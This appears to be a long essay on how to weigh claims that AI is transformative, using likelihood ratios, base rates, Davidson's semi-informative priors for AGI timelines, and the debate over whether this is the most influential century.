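| A randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 |
| In wide use | 1 |

Scientists made these promises in the best journals, after other scientists had reviewed their work. A company founder's post on social media gets no such review.

The count of successes is a little low, because medicine is slow. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years from a basic discovery to the first highly cited study in people, among discoveries that got that far. If half of the successes were still to come, the final number in wide use might be two instead of one. The study shows how rarely bold promises came true, but not whether findings with such promises did better or worse than others, because it had no comparison group of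 findings published without them.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, wanted to know where exaggeration gets in. They compared 462 press releases about health from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. As *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* reports, 40% of the releases gave advice that the paper didn't support, and a third treated a mere association as cause and effect. Exaggerated stories were far more common when the release had already exaggerated:

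| Kind of exaggeration | Stories that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | After a sober release |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Association presented as a cause | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 86% | 10% |

This correlation does not prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories, because journalists may have found the same results exciting on their own. A third of the releases made the same mistake of treating correlation as cause. But *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) found the same association in releases from 2014 and 2015. Copying is the obvious explanation, so six newspaper stories may all repeat one press officer's sentence.

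The universities seem to have gained nothing by exaggerating, since exaggerated press releases didn't attract more coverage. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, also found no sign that caveats deterred journalists. This surprising result may not hold for social media, where nobody has to persuade an editor.

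### The likelihood ratio of an interested claim

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is a real breakthrough, and somebody who has tried it says that it is. By Bayes' rule, what the listener should think then depends on the speaker's habits:

| Speaker | Says so if it is true | Says so if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A founder who is raising money | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |
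| An excitable reviewer | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| A reviewer who is hard to impress | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |

The founder may be honest, but the statement is weak evidence because the listener would probably have heard it even if it were false. Ten such statements would raise the probability to about 45% if the founders had formed their opinions independently, but founders read one another's posts, so the real figure would be lower.

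Silence from the same founder would be more informative than praise. The founder stays silent 10% of the time if the system is a breakthrough and 20% of the time if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Silence therefore lowers the probability of a breakthrough from 20% to 11%. Admissions that hurt the speaker's interests are informative for the same reason.

These ratios apply to the bare statement that something is a breakthrough. If the founder also publishes the system for anyone to test, the test results are separate evidence, and their value doesn't depend on the founder's motives.

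### Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the small AI company OthersideAI, posted an essay on X that became one of the most widely seen claims about AI. Fortune published a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), which compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus and the world was about three weeks from changing completely. Shumer wrote that AI now did the technical part of his job, and that he would describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product that was usually perfect. He expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years, and warned that no job done on a screen was safe in the medium term.

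Marcus replied to Matt Shumer's essay within days, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) put the count at 73 million views on 12 February, warning that X's figures aren't always reliable, and Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* puts it at more than 80 million. X can count the same person several times, and many viewers will have scrolled past the post. The count shows that the essay was striking and well timed, but not whether it was right.

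Shumer told his readers that he had spent six years building an AI start-up and investing in the field, and he invited them to follow him on X to learn which model was best. He had made a bold claim before, in September 2024, when he announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. Outside testers couldn't reproduce its scores. Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself, and his partner on the project later blamed some of the scores on a bug in the testing code. Some people accused him of fraud, but an over-excited person could have made the same announcement sincerely. His sincerity hardly matters for judging the essay, because either way he had announced a breakthrough that wasn't there.

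He was also in the position where MacKenzie found people had the fewest doubts. By his own account, he builds on foundations others laid and is just "close enough to feel the ground shake first".

Marcus objected that Shumer gave no data on how often the finished apps contained errors. The longer version of the essay cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they referred to a 50% success rate and to programming tasks only. Shumer also left out a 2025 METR study in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those programmers used much weaker tools, but the result is a serious problem for an argument that rests mainly on personal experience. As a counterexample, Marcus cited the experience of the journalist Kelsey Piper, whose AI assistant replaced correct recordings of English speech sounds in her app with generated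 ones that were subtly wrong. He conceded that something had recently changed, and that people could now leave the best systems to work alone for longer.

Other critics accepted what Shumer wrote about capability but attacked the comparison with Covid. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, pointed out that a virus spreads regardless of human institutions, while AI has to get past purchasing departments, regulators and liability rules. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt*, thought the comparison would frighten people away from a useful tool. Some of the criticism was just point-scoring. Pavón had "no doubt" that Shumer had used AI to write the essay, while Marcus quoted a friend who asked why Shumer hadn't used it if it was so good.

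Ten months later, several of Shumer's claims can be checked.

| Claim in February 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The debate about whether AI is "hitting a wall" is over | Right, as the autumn's mathematics showed |
| Today's models will be obsolete in a year | Nearly right already, since newer models have replaced both of those he recommended |
| If AI "kind of works" on a task now, it will almost certainly do it "near perfectly" in six months | Wrong as a general rule, since no model in Hong's test of office work met the standard for an employee |
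| The capability for "massive disruption" could exist by the end of the year | Too vague to score |
| Half of entry-level office jobs will go within one to five years, a forecast he took from Amodei | Not due until 2027 at the earliest |

Shumer's comparison with Covid has held up worst. American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April, and no comparable rise has followed his essay. In November 2026, Axios reported that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US had found a fall in white-collar employment of about 700,000 since April 2023, with AI as a possible cause. That is a serious loss if AI caused it, but it began almost three years before the essay and came from firms not hiring rather than from sudden layoffs. Shumer was roughly right about how fast the technology would improve, but he expected its effects to follow sooner than they have.

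### The Erdős problems and the 722 manuscripts

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, keeps a website that lists which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his site listed a problem as open, it meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems, which is a very different achievement from solving them itself. The search was still useful, since some of the papers were obscure and Bloom hadn't known about them. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post.

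A year later OpenAI made a much larger claim. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts (0.4%) the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes checking proofs by computer, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

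The company had as much to gain in 2026 as in 2025, so its motives can't explain why one announcement failed and the other held up. Weil's post gave a total that readers had to take on trust, whereas the manuscripts gave mathematicians the arguments themselves. A false proof is very unlikely to pass a computer check, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is enormous, whoever announces it. Knowing the number of problems attempted also helps, because 372 successes would suggest a different level of ability if the model had tried only 400.

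Computer checking would not have prevented the 2025 mistake, however. The proofs that GPT-5 found were valid, but Weil was wrong to say they were new, and only a search of the literature could have shown that they weren't.

### Whether costly acts say more

A listener might learn more from what people give up than from what they say. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an act can carry information if it is harder for an insincere person than for a sincere one. Anyone can say that AI is becoming dangerous, but a company that loses money by slowing down seems more likely to mean it.

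On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The AI Futures Project then modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research is continuing during the delay, which probably explains much of the gap between six weeks and three days.

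Two or three days is a small gain in safety, but the strength of the delay as a signal depends on how much it costs Anthropic. At the yearly rate of $65 billion that Todd gives for September, six weeks of revenue is about $7.5 billion. Existing models keep selling during the delay, so the loss must be a small fraction of that, and a company preparing to list its shares may gain something from looking responsible. Suppose a company that truly feared its next model would announce such a delay 60% of the time, and one that mainly wanted good publicity would do so 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 2, which makes the announcement stronger evidence than a founder's praise, but still modest. The pause on releases probably costs more, and it would be stronger evidence the longer it lasted.

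Even a very expensive act is evidence only of what somebody believes. Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill both bought railway shares during the British railway mania, according to The Economist, and a crash followed. Investors were right that railways would transform the country, but they overestimated the profits. The enormous sums now going into data centres are likewise evidence that investors expect a great deal from AI, but not that they are right.

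A public bet is easier to interpret because the speaker loses something only if the claim turns out false. Few people who make the largest claims about AI have offered a bet with clear terms.

### Dismissing a claim because the speaker gains

Many people treat a speaker's interest in a claim as a reason to think it false, which goes further than ignoring the claim. For the founder's praise to lower a listener's estimate of the chance of success from 20% to 5%, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 0.2, meaning the founder would be nearly five times as likely to praise a failure as a success. That can happen, for example if firms with a working product are too busy selling it to boast, but the listener would need a reason to think it is happening.

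Luu has noticed that many AI sceptics answer critics by calling everyone who disagrees a self-interested liar. He describes a case in which that suspicion was wrong. Ed Zitron added up Anthropic's reported revenue for 2025, got $3.6 billion and suggested that the company's figures didn't make sense. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet and found that Zitron had left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated the two months from late August as one. With those errors fixed, the company's figures were consistent.

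Sceptics have interests too. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks the surest way to build a following is to take a clear, strong stance, and that the attention then pushes people towards more extreme ones. That applies to Zitron's newsletter as much as to Shumer's essay. Chilson and Frazier both hold positions at the Abundance Institute, and used their reply to Shumer to call for laws that would limit restrictions on AI. Ignoring everyone with a stake would leave few informed people to listen to, because most people who have seen the newest models work for the companies that sell them.

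Promising findings can even be more likely to get tested when someone has a financial interest in them. Among the 101 medical findings, those with an author from industry were about ten times as likely to be tested in people, and those with industry funding about three times as likely. Companies can pay for trials, and they may also pick the better ideas, so the figures don't show that industry scientists made more accurate promises. A finding that reaches a trial can also fail it. But a reader in 1983 who ignored every article with a company's name on it would have missed many of the findings that doctors later tested.

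## Base rates for imminent transformation

A base rate gives people a starting probability that doesn't depend on trusting whoever makes a claim. People who argue about AI mostly use four reference classes, which give very different probabilities: general-purpose technologies, changes in the growth rate of the world economy, sudden jumps in technical performance, and earlier claims that a transformation was close.

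### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology starts out crude, improves for a long time and ends up with many uses across the economy, as electricity did. In *Economic Transformations*, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar argue that technological revolutions have periodically transformed the West over the last 10,000 years. They list 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet.

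The 24 technologies arrived at an average rate of one every 417 years, which implies about a 2.4% chance of a new one per decade. But 13 of them arrived between about 1780 and 2005, when the book came out. At that rate, one every 17 years, the chance of at least one in a decade is about 44%. The higher figure is a better guide to the 2030s, because today's economy has far more in common with that of 1990 than with that of 3000 BC. But part of the increase may only reflect how people divide up recent history. The list has separate entries for the combustion engine, the car and mass production, but a single entry for the domestication of all plants.

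This class is too broad for an epochal claim. It lists lean production, a way of running factories with little waste, alongside agriculture. Only three of Silver's examples of level 9 technologies are on the list: agriculture, the wheel and the printing press. Adding nuclear weapons makes four in 10,000 years, or 0.4% per decade.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* defines general-purpose technologies by their technical characteristics, not their economic effects, and accepts that some marginal cases will stay uncertain. AI very probably qualifies. Under this definition, calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore doesn't show how large its effects will be, though people often use the term as if it did.

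### Changes in the growth rate of the world economy

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, modelled two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and growth in each period was about a hundred times as fast as in the one before. He thought this weakly suggested that a fourth period might begin within a century. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. A hundredfold acceleration would make it double every 12 weeks.

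The base rate for such a change depends on how one measures time. Two changes in two million years is a rate of 0.001% per decade, and two in the 10,000 years since farming began is 0.2%. Time can also be measured in doublings of output. A change comes after output grows by a factor of a few hundred, or roughly once every eight doublings (2^8 = 256). At 3% annual growth, output completes about 0.43 of a doubling in a decade, which gives a chance of about 5%.

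Counting doublings makes the most sense, because inventions come from people and resources, and there were very few of either for most of those two million years. But a rate based on two events could easily be several times too high or too low. The early data are also poor, since Hanson relied on estimates of prehistoric population.

Karnofsky (2021), in *A note on historical economic growth*, considers the possibility that growth accelerated continuously, with each increase in output helping to produce the next, in which case there would be no separate periods to count. He concludes that advanced technology could plausibly cause explosive growth either way. World growth hasn't accelerated for the past half-century, which fits Hanson's separate periods better than continuous acceleration.

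### Sudden jumps in technical trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends, such as the size of warships and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, if the world's longest bridge had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new one added 500 metres at once, the jump would be worth 100 years. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump worth ten years or more, and 15 had one worth a century or more, though the researchers were less sure about some of these jumps than others. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts ten events that clearly and abruptly added more than a century of progress. Penicillin isn't among them because it didn't produce even a ten-year jump in the trend for American deaths from syphilis.

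Fifteen of the 38 trends (39%) had a large jump at some point, but that isn't the chance of a sudden jump in AI. The researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps, and AI Impacts (2015) describes the result as a "loose upper bound" on how often jumps happen in similar trends. The 39% also isn't a chance per decade. If the trends covered 150 years each on average, the ten clear events would give about 1.8% per trend per decade.

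A technical jump is also different from a social transformation. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, made messages much faster but failed within weeks. Electricity transformed society over decades without a single jump. These figures are therefore more useful for judging how much warning people might get than how much AI will change society.

### Earlier claims of imminent transformation

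Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of past claims that a transformation was close. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, suggests collecting predictions of transformative technology from about 1850 to 1920 and checking how many came true, but leaves this for future research. The success rate would depend heavily on what the list included. It would be close to zero if religious prophecies of the end of the world counted, and probably higher if only engineers' claims about machines that already worked did. Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predicted dates for human-level AI can't replace such a list because they all concern one technology.

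| Reference class | Count | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, last 10,000 years | 24 | 2.4% |
| General-purpose technologies, 1780–2005 | 13 | 44% |
| Silver's level 9 examples, last 10,000 years | 4 | 0.4% |
| New growth period, counted in years since farming began | 2 | 0.2% |
| New growth period, counted in doublings of output | 1 per 8 doublings | About 5% |
| Jump of a century or more in one technical trend | 10 in 38 trends | About 1.8%, probably less |
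| Claims of imminent transformation | No full count | Unknown |

The highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest. For a change as big as farming or industry, the relevant rows range from 0.2% to about 5%, so the 1% used in earlier examples is reasonable but not precise.

### Davidson's formula

In a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson took up the narrower question of when AGI would arrive. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. To get a starting probability, he imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI research each year and that AGI hadn't yet arrived.

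He started with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events with an unknown but constant chance of happening. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. With each year as a trial, 64 years without AGI gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the next 16.

Davidson rejected this answer because the rule gives absurd results at the beginning. With n = 0 the chance is 1/2, so the scientists at Dartmouth in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Redefining a trial as a month would raise the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about AI would have changed.

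His solution was to choose the first year's chance separately. Laplace's rule works as if people had already seen one success and one failure before the first trial. Davidson kept the one imaginary success but allowed any number of imaginary failures, b. The chance in the first year, f, is then 1/(1 + b), so 1 + b equals 1/f. Each real year without AGI adds another failure:

chance in the next year = 1/(1 + b + n) = 1/(1/f + n)

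Setting f = 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice was f = 1/300, as if there had been 299 earlier failures. By the end of 2026 AI research had gone 70 years without producing AGI, so the chance for 2027 is 1/(300 + 70), or about 0.27%.

The chance that ten years pass without AGI is the product of the chances of failing each year. Those chances are 369/370 in 2027, 370/371 in 2028, and so on to 378/379 in 2036. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 369/379. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%.

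### How much the inputs matter

The result depends mostly on f, which Davidson chose by looking at four further reference classes. The most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years, but fields that failed are less likely to be on such a list. From this class he derived a cautious f of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society suggested a value below 1/130, and technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 suggested one below 1/100.

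The fourth class had the best data but was the least relevant. Mathematicians had solved about one in 170 notable unsolved conjectures per year. That rate predates the AI results of 2026, and a base rate can go out of date when the process behind it changes.

Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for f. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful guide to the method, mistakenly gives his best guess for f as 4%. The 4% was his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, using f = 1/300.

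The other choice is when to start counting failures. Davidson mostly used 1956. He also tried 2000, roughly when people could first afford computing power comparable to the brain's, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. Applying his formula to the ten years from 2027 to 2036 gives:

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1650 | From 1956 | From 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
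| 1/50 | 2.3% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| 1/100 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date matters a lot to an optimist but hardly at all to a pessimist, because someone who always thought AGI would take centuries learns little from its absence so far. The estimates in the 1650 column are also too low, because they give a year in the seventeenth century, before computers existed, the same weight as 2025.

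Davidson got higher figures by changing what counts as a trial. He counted each 1% increase in the total research effort to date, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system, as one trial, so a fast-growing field has many trials a year. His central estimates for the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing power. He combined these, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and reached 8% overall, with a range of 1% to 18%.

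Those figures date from 2021. Davidson also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. That is the fairest version of his estimate to use today, and it is less than twice the 2.6% from the simple formula.

His assumptions about computing have proved less accurate. In his central case, the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2036, but somebody has already spent that much. More attempts have therefore failed by now than he expected, which lowers the estimated probability. But if spending keeps growing this fast, there will also be more attempts in the next ten years, which raises it.

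### Objections to the method

A reader's comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the method "useless" because there was no clear first trial, and so no sensible probability that it would succeed. "Useless" is too strong, because the "first trial" expresses how hard a problem looks at the outset, and people have reasonable opinions about that. But the comment is right that nobody can measure f, the probability that the first trial succeeds, and the result depends mostly on f.

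Another commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that the same prior should work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and a way to overcome ageing. This is a useful test, because a method that predicts many such breakthroughs must be wrong. For ten such technologies, each with 70 years of failure behind it, the formula with f = 1/300 predicts about 0.26 successes in ten years, which is believable. With f = 1/50 and no failures yet, it predicts an implausible 1.7. Davidson used this kind of reasoning to argue for keeping f below 1/100.

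The formula also treats AGI as equally easy to build in any year, though researchers probably need several breakthroughs, some of which depend on others. Davidson tested models with several steps, which gave much lower chances in the early years but came within a factor of two of the simple formula after a few decades. That agreement holds only without assumptions about how many steps remain.

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it, and Davidson's 8% has little. A coin tossed ten thousand times and a bent coin never tossed might both be given a 50% chance of heads, but a sensible person would bet much more cautiously on the second.

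### Adding evidence about AI itself

By design, the formula does not account for what AI systems can do. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made its near-term figures too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. In 2026 the omission probably makes those figures too low.

Bayes' rule can account for the missing evidence. A 2.6% chance is odds of 10 to 369. If the evidence is ten times as likely when AGI arrives by 2036 as when it doesn't, the odds become 100 to 369, a probability of about 21%. The table shows results for other values of f and other likelihood ratios, counting from 1956.

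| Chance in the first year | No evidence | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 3% | 9% | 22% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 8% | 21% | 45% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 15% | 37% | 64% |

Two people who accept Davidson's method can therefore reach 3% and 64% without either making a mistake in arithmetic.

Whether the evidence justifies a ratio of 10 depends on how often similar evidence has appeared when AGI wasn't close. Impressive results alone are too common to justify it. AI surprised experts with theorem proving in the 1950s, expert systems in the 1980s, chess in 1997 and the board game Go in 2016, and AGI didn't follow within ten years of any of these. Those results fall in four of the seven decades since 1956, so even if a surprising result were certain to appear in the decade before AGI, the ratio would be only 1 ÷ (4/7), or about 1.75.

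More specific evidence can support a higher likelihood ratio. In 2026 AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, wrote most of the code at leading AI companies and did part of those companies' research. No earlier decade produced anything similar, but seven decades are too few to show that such a combination is very rare without AGI. Laplace's rule gives an event that has happened in none of seven trials a 1/9 chance of happening in the next, so the ratio is at most 9. AI's own history can support a ratio of about 10 only on generous assumptions. A ratio of 100 would require an argument about how AI works, for example that automated research will quickly remove the remaining obstacles.

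Evidence against imminent AGI also counts, though some of it is weaker than it looks. The models failed Hong's test of office work, which is strong evidence that AGI has not arrived and fairly good evidence that it won't arrive next year. The failure is only weak evidence against AGI by 2036, because systems ten years away from AGI would probably fail such a test too.

Models get better at mathematics and programming largely through the same improvements, so a likelihood ratio of 10 for each can't be multiplied to give 100. Davidson's estimate based on computing power already includes the growth in computing, so anyone who starts from it should update only on what the systems turned out to do with that computing.

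The 21% is also a probability for capability alone, so the figure for a whole epochal claim would be lower.

### What failed claims can show

Davidson's formula uses the number of years without AGI but not the number of people who predicted it. This is correct, because failed predictions add no information about the date beyond the fact that those years passed without AGI. If AGI can arrive only once, every claim that it will come before its actual date must fail. Claims that it would arrive by 2000 would have failed whether the true date is 2030 or 2300. We already know that AGI didn't arrive before 2026, and the failed predictions don't help to choose between later dates.

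Years without AGI lower its estimated probability less than people tend to think. With f = 1/300 and no failures, the ten-year chance would be 10/309, or 3.2%. Seventy years of failure reduce it to 2.6%. They also do little to show that AGI is impossible. Davidson found that a person who began 20% confident that AGI is impossible, and otherwise used f = 1/300, should have been only 23% confident by 2020. He concluded that the failures so far can't by themselves justify a very low chance of AGI by 2036. Anyone who gives a figure near 1% must have expected from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

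Repeated failure does count in some situations:

- **It counts against a source.** A person who announces a breakthrough every year gives listeners a reason to ignore the next announcement, though not to believe the opposite.
- **It counts when each claim could have succeeded separately.** If enthusiasts called 50 different technologies epochal and none was, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 52. Airships, nuclear power and 3D printing each had an independent opportunity to prove the enthusiasts right, whereas 50 predictions of AGI are about one event.
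- **It counts against a theory that predicted success by now.** Imagine a theory on which AGI had a 5% chance of arriving in every year after computers matched the brain's power, around 2000. The chance of getting through the next 26 years without AGI would be 0.95^26, or about 26%. A person who gave even odds to this theory and to one on which AGI was certain to take longer should now give the first theory about 21%.

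As the last case shows, failures should lower the estimates of confident optimists the most. For someone who started with f = 1/50, seventy years without AGI cut the chance of AGI within ten years from 17% to under 8%.

### MacAskill's argument about the most influential time

Some philosophers think base rates count heavily against claims that the present is unusually important. In 2011 the British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because humanity is passing through its most dangerous and decisive period. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2022), William MacAskill argues that this is probably false. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and his question was partly about when to give money. If the best opportunities come later, altruists should invest now and give later. The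 Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives the example of one dollar invested at 5% a year, which grows to about $17,000 in 200 years.

MacAskill calls a time influential if resources spent directly then, rather than invested, can be expected to do a great deal of good. His first argument is that if humanity survives for a very long time, very few people can live at the most influential time, so people alive now are very unlikely to be among them. If there were a million centuries in total, the prior probability that a given century is the most influential would be one in a million. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 post where he first set out the argument, MacAskill notes that many effective altruists seem to put the probability for the present above 10%. Raising it from one in a million to 10% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio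 of about 111,000.

He doubts that any argument about the future is that strong. *Are we living at the 'hinge of history'?* (2020) quotes him as saying that anyone who reasons their way to this conclusion should think it "more likely that our reasoning has gone wrong". As with the diplomats' marks on their cables, a usually reliable signal of something rare enough will still be wrong most of the times it appears.

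Second, he extrapolates from the past. People today know much more about how to improve the distant future than people did in 1600. If that trend continues, people in 2400 will know even more, and this century won't be the most influential.

Ordinary evidence can overcome a very low starting probability. The chance that a particular set of numbers will win a lottery can be one in many millions, yet people rightly believe a newspaper that prints the winning numbers, because a misprint would be unlikely to produce exactly those. MacAskill's argument therefore also requires that people fairly often make mistakes when reasoning about the special importance of their own time. That seems plausible, but the error rate is hard to estimate. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* criticizes MacAskill for not stating his own probability, either before or after considering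 the evidence.

### The replies of Ord and Mogensen

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, objected in the comments under the 2019 post that MacAskill shouldn't spread the probability evenly over all future centuries. Some decisive events, such as extinction or a permanent world dictatorship, can happen only once and prevent later ones. Early centuries are therefore more likely to contain the decisive event, because a later century can contain it only if no earlier one did.

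The argument leads back to Laplace's rule, with centuries as trials. The results below are illustrations of the approach, not Ord's own estimates:

| Where the count starts | Centuries without a decisive event | Chance for the next century |
|---|---|---|
| First modern humans | About 3,000 | 0.03% |
| First farming | About 100 | 1% |
| About 1800 | 2 | 25% |

The last row has the fault Davidson found in Laplace's rule, because with so few trials the answer comes almost entirely from the rule's optimistic starting point. But even the estimate in the first row is about 300 times higher than one in a million. Ord's objection is convincing for events that can happen only once, but less so if "influential" just means that money has a large effect, because that effect can rise and fall many times.

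Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition ambiguous. Parfit was concerned with whether this era decides how well the rest of history goes, which is a different question from how much good a unit of resources can do. A century could settle humanity's fate and still be a poor time to spend money, if nobody then knew what would help.

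Mogensen also objects to how MacAskill turns an uncertain future into a probability. Because the total number of people who will ever live, N, is unknown, the correct starting point is the average of 1/N over the possible totals, not 1 divided by the average total. The same applies to centuries. Suppose there is a 10% chance that history lasts 3,010 centuries in all, and so is nearly over, and a 90% chance that it lasts ten million. Dividing 1 by the average gives about one in nine million, while averaging the two fractions gives about one in 30,000. Almost all of the second figure comes from the short future, which is the outcome Parfit feared. MacAskill therefore gets his tiny number partly by assuming that humanity will survive, which is the point in dispute.

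Together, the two replies seriously weaken the one-in-a-million starting estimate. They don't show that this century is the most influential, and MacAskill's second argument, about growing knowledge, needs a separate answer.

### Karnofsky's case for the most important century

Karnofsky made the positive case in a series of essays in 2021. He argued first that the present is already strange by historical standards. If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, or more than one economy the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at today's pace must therefore end within a period short compared with human history, through a slowdown, a collapse, or a burst of much faster growth that reaches the limits sooner.

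He then argued that AI could cause such a burst this century. Machines that could do research would help design better machines, and copying them would be much faster than raising and educating people. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* explains that standard economic models typically predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers very effectively, because more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about half by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

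The first argument is sound but supports a weaker claim than the title of his series suggests. If rapid growth is equally likely to end in any century of the 8,200 years, the chance that it ends in this one is about 1.2%. That is far higher than one in a million, but nearly all of the remaining increase to two thirds has to come from the evidence about AI. Karnofsky relied partly on work that Open Philanthropy had commissioned, including Davidson's report, so his estimate and Davidson's don't independently confirm each other. Karnofsky's odds were also much higher than Davidson's central estimate of 20% for AGI by 2100. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that another of the organisation's reports gave a median of about 30 years, and that Davidson's implied a significantly longer wait.

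The claim that AI is an epochal change doesn't depend on Karnofsky's conclusion that this could be the most important century. Only one century can be the most important, but many changes can be epochal, as farming, printing and industry were. Even if MacAskill is right that some later century will matter more, AI could still change this one as much as farming changed the world of the first farmers.
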